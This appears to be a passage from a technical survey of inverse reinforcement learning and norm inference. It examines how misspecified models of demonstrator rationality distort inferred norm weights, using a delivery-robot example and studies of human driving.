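Even rare accidents can distort the inferred weights. Suppose the delivery robot has a weight of 3 for the grass norm and 1 for the deadline. It follows the Boltzmann model at β = 5, except that on one trip in a thousand it accidentally drives straight across the lawn, a route it would otherwise almost never take. An observer who has unlimited data and knows β, but leaves accidents out of the model, will infer weights of 0.95 for the grass norm and 0 for the deadline.

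The observer could add a small probability of a random slip to the model. The model would then have three unknowns, but the shares of three routes give only two independent numbers, so the observer would also need trips on another map.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards in general. It measures the distance between the true and the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order. It finds that very mild errors in the model of behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

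Some conclusions are safer than others. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who uses the per-action Boltzmann model on a demonstrator who behaves differently:

- The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state is always the best one. The frequencies of the other actions can follow any pattern, as long as none is zero.
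- The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the observer's sole mistake is the value of β.
- If the observer has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor, neither guarantee holds.

The power-law demonstrator from the previous section illustrates the first two results. The Boltzmann model correctly identified route B as the best route, but it gave a weight ratio of 3.71 instead of 2.84. An observer who wants to know the best behavior in the same environment can therefore tolerate more error than one who wants to know how much each norm matters.

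The condition in the first result is stricter than it looks. On the lawn with ten corners, a demonstrator who follows the causal-entropy model heads for the lawn on 84 percent of trips, only because there are more ways to cross it. If route B branches off first, an observer using the per-action model would conclude that the lawn is the better side.

These proofs also assume that the observer can find a reward that reproduces the behavior exactly. A reward with one weight for each of a few norms usually can't do this, so the guarantees may not apply. However, Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the failures. They also expect a slightly wrong discount factor to cause only slight errors, although their 2022 analysis does not cover this case.

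#### Why the data cannot reveal the pattern of mistakes

Without further assumptions, an observer cannot learn the demonstrator's pattern of mistakes from the same trips as the weights. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behavior. Any reward fits any behavior under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.

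Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help. The planner that ignores its reward is among the simplest explanations, because it needs little more than a description of the behavior. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed. In the delivery example, weights of (1.50, 0.41) at β = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as weights of (−1.50, −0.41) at β = −1. Under the second set of values, being late and driving on grass increase the robot's reward, and the robot tends to choose the options with the lowest reward.

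The norm model rules out that twin by requiring β and the weights to be non-negative. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that the observer has to bring to the data. It is easy to accept, because few people would say that someone who wanted to break a norm was following it. The assumption that mistakes become exponentially rarer as their cost rises is harder to justify, and the twin argument shows why a good fit to one set of trips can't confirm it.

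#### Later proposals

Recent work tries to limit the errors caused by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Villin and colleagues consider a demonstrator that is slightly but consistently wrong about the goal, so one reward close to the true one explains its behavior in every environment. They find that the inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator performs. This result covers a demonstrator with a different β, whose loss grows with the square of the mismatch, but not one whose lapses depend on the situation.

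*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one choice to the next, with lower values where bias is likely. Its subject is the training of language models from people's preferences between pairs of answers, but the paper suggests that the idea could extend to demonstrations. For norm weights, the gradient from trip $k$ would become

$$\beta_k \left( E_{\beta_k w}[v] - v(\tau_k) \right)$$

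so a trip with β near zero would barely affect the weights. The observer could use a low β for trips that the demonstrator made in a hurry. The difficulty is to identify those trips by some other sign than the violations themselves, since otherwise the observer would simply discard the evidence against a high weight.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a demonstrator would need to know the value of every action perfectly to choose with exact Boltzmann probabilities, and someone who is still learning lacks that knowledge. A courier in their first week may take the paved path because they do not yet know it will make them late.

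### Ignorance and disregard

A courier who has never heard of the grass norm behaves exactly like one who knows it and gives it no weight, but a sign by the lawn would change only the first courier's behavior.

When only some demonstrators are ignorant of a norm, a single set of weights can also misrepresent the group. For example, half the trips might come from a robot with the fitted weights and half from one that gives the deadline the same weight but doesn't know about the grass norm. An observer who pools the trips will infer weights of about 0.11 for the grass norm and 0 for the deadline, although both robots give weight to the deadline.

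Oldenburg and Tan make the opposite assumption: their simulated learner treats every other agent as certain of all the norms. They admit that this may be false, but without it the learner would have to infer what each agent believes. The assumption led the learner to misjudge an obligation on farmers to pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase a moving cleaner. From these failures, the learner often inferred that the norm did not exist, and its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps.

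The same assumption can lead agents to create norms. In another experiment, three agents started without established norms. Each tried out possible norms and treated the others' behavior as evidence of what the norms were. They came to agree on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An outside observer could correctly infer that these agents follow the norms, but would be wrong to assume that anyone had a reason for them.

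An observer cannot distinguish ignorance of the norm from disregard for it by collecting more observations of the same kind, because both predict the same trips. The observer needs to know what the demonstrator has been told, or to tell the demonstrator about the norm and see whether their behavior changes.

### Norms without a fixed exchange rate

In a weighted sum, two steps on the grass are always twice as bad as one, and enough lateness can justify any number of them. Some people treat certain norms as inviolable, which calls for a priority order or a hard constraint. Others allow themselves a limited amount of misconduct. The framework that Glazier and colleagues start from can represent both with a budget for the total cost of violations. A budget of zero makes a constraint hard. With a budget of one step on the grass, the delivery robot could clip a corner to save time, but no amount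 of lateness would justify a second step.

Exchange rates can also change with the situation. Glazier and colleagues give the example of a driver who keeps to the speed limit except in an emergency. A defender of fixed weights can write the situation into the norms:

$$\text{G}(\neg\text{emergency} \to \neg\text{speeding}), \qquad \text{G}(\text{emergency} \to \neg\text{speeding})$$

Each norm gets its own weight, and the second weight can be small. This works well when the observer knows which situations matter and can recognize them, although every distinction adds a norm and makes the product automaton larger. If the observer misses the distinction, the driver appears to speed at random.

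#### Shifting attention

It is harder to repair the model if the exchange rate changes while the person is deciding. Multi-alternative decision field theory, the psychological model that Glazier and colleagues use, describes a choice as a series of moments. At each moment, the person attends to one attribute, compares each option with the average of the others on that attribute, and adds the result to a running preference:

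$$p_{t+1} = S \, p_t + C M a_{t+1}$$

The matrix $M$ holds the value of each option on each attribute, and $a_{t+1}$ selects the attribute the person is attending to. $C$ compares the options on that attribute. $S$ carries over earlier preferences and lets similar options weaken each other. The person chooses after a fixed time or when the preference for one option reaches a threshold.

Suppose the delivery robot decides this way, attends to the grass at 60 percent of moments and to the deadline at the rest, and adds up its preferences without any weakening. If it has only one moment to decide, it takes route B 60 percent of the time, route A 40 percent, and never route C. With five moments, it takes route C about 35 percent of the time, and with very long deliberation it almost always takes route C. An observer who fitted weights would therefore get different results for hurried and unhurried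 trips, even though the robot's attention to each norm has not changed.

Glazier and colleagues prove that decision field theory can capture the compromise effect, in which people favor a middle option over two extremes. In their example, an agent that only pursues its goal would choose three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and an agent that also respects the constraints would choose them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of these distributions gives the middle action a probability of 1/3, so averaging can never make it the clear favorite, whereas decision field theory can.

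This result does not count against the Boltzmann model, because the model adds costs rather than probabilities. Adding the costs that produce the two sets of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and normalizing. The middle action is then the most likely, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Similarly, the delivery robot's route C can have the lowest weighted cost.

Under the Boltzmann model, adding a route never changes the odds between two existing routes, but under decision field theory it can, because each option's value depends on what else is available. Psychologists have observed such shifts in people. In the attraction effect, for example, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes people choose that existing option more often.

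The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Glazier and colleagues prove that with enough attributes it can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, so a good fit alone is no evidence that people think this way.

### Demonstrators who follow no norms

Kasenberg and colleagues argue that inferring norms can be useful even if the demonstrator cares only about rewards and has no norms. They appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. Similarly, an inferred norm may predict the demonstrator's behavior well even if the demonstrator never represents it. It also gives the observer a compact rule that people can read and discuss.

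To test this, they ran 50 trials on a four-by-four grid where every cell had a random reward and 20 percent of moves went in the wrong direction. An optimal agent produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps. Their 2017 algorithm then searched for formulas that described the behavior, and a second agent followed the formulas without knowing the rewards. In many cases, it earned nearly as much as the original agent.

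The test was probably easy for norms. In such a world, the best plan is usually to go to a rewarding cell and stay there, which a short formula such as "always be in this cell" describes well. The observer had a proposition for every cell, so it could state that formula directly. When the search returned several formulas, the researchers plotted the results for all of them, though an observer would not know which would earn the most. The experiment also inferred only formulas, so it offers no evidence that weights would be meaningful for such an agent.

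A useful description can also stop working when circumstances change. The robot that avoids grass only to save its battery looks just like one with a norm against driving on grass. If the ground freezes and driving on it no longer drains the battery, the first robot will start crossing the lawn.

### Evidence from real people

Almost all the tests of norm inference use simulated demonstrators. People do break norms by degrees, as a model with finite weights requires. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how closely drivers in six American cities kept to two traffic rules, using recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. For the safety distance, they divided the gap to the next vehicle by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. For speed, they divided the limit by the driver's speed. In both cases, 1 means full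 compliance.

| Rule | Average score | Full compliance | Larger violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | 0.867 | over half of drivers | about a fifth score below 0.75 |
| Speed limit | 0.967 | over 60 percent | scores below 0.75 are rare |

A speed score of 0.75 means driving a third over the limit. So small violations were common and large ones were less common, which fits the Boltzmann model but also fits many other models.

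These averages can't be read as weights, because the study does not record what each driver could have done instead or what they would have gained by it. On average, drivers fell short of the distance rule by four times as much as the speed rule, but they don't necessarily care four times as much about the speed rule. A driver can also have too small a gap because another car has just cut in. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that higher fines may explain the better compliance with speed limits, in which case a fitted weight would partly measure fear of punishment.

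Other studies of people each test a different part of the model:

| Study | Human data | What it tested | What a direct test would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | taxi trips in Pittsburgh | whether a Boltzmann model predicts routes | norms |
| Bobu and colleagues | choices between paths on a screen | whether similar paths count separately | norms, and trips that people really made |
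| Chang and colleagues | judgments of driving trajectories | whether ranked rules match preferences | weights, and the judges' own driving |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | recorded driving | how far drivers depart from two rules | weights, and each driver's alternatives |

A direct test would infer people's norm weights from one set of conflicts and use them to predict how often the same people choose each option in another set. None of these studies does that. Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models, so some mismatch is likely. A model can predict well despite a mismatch. As an example of how to check this, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 economics study in which a model of rational choice, fitted only to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behavior would change.
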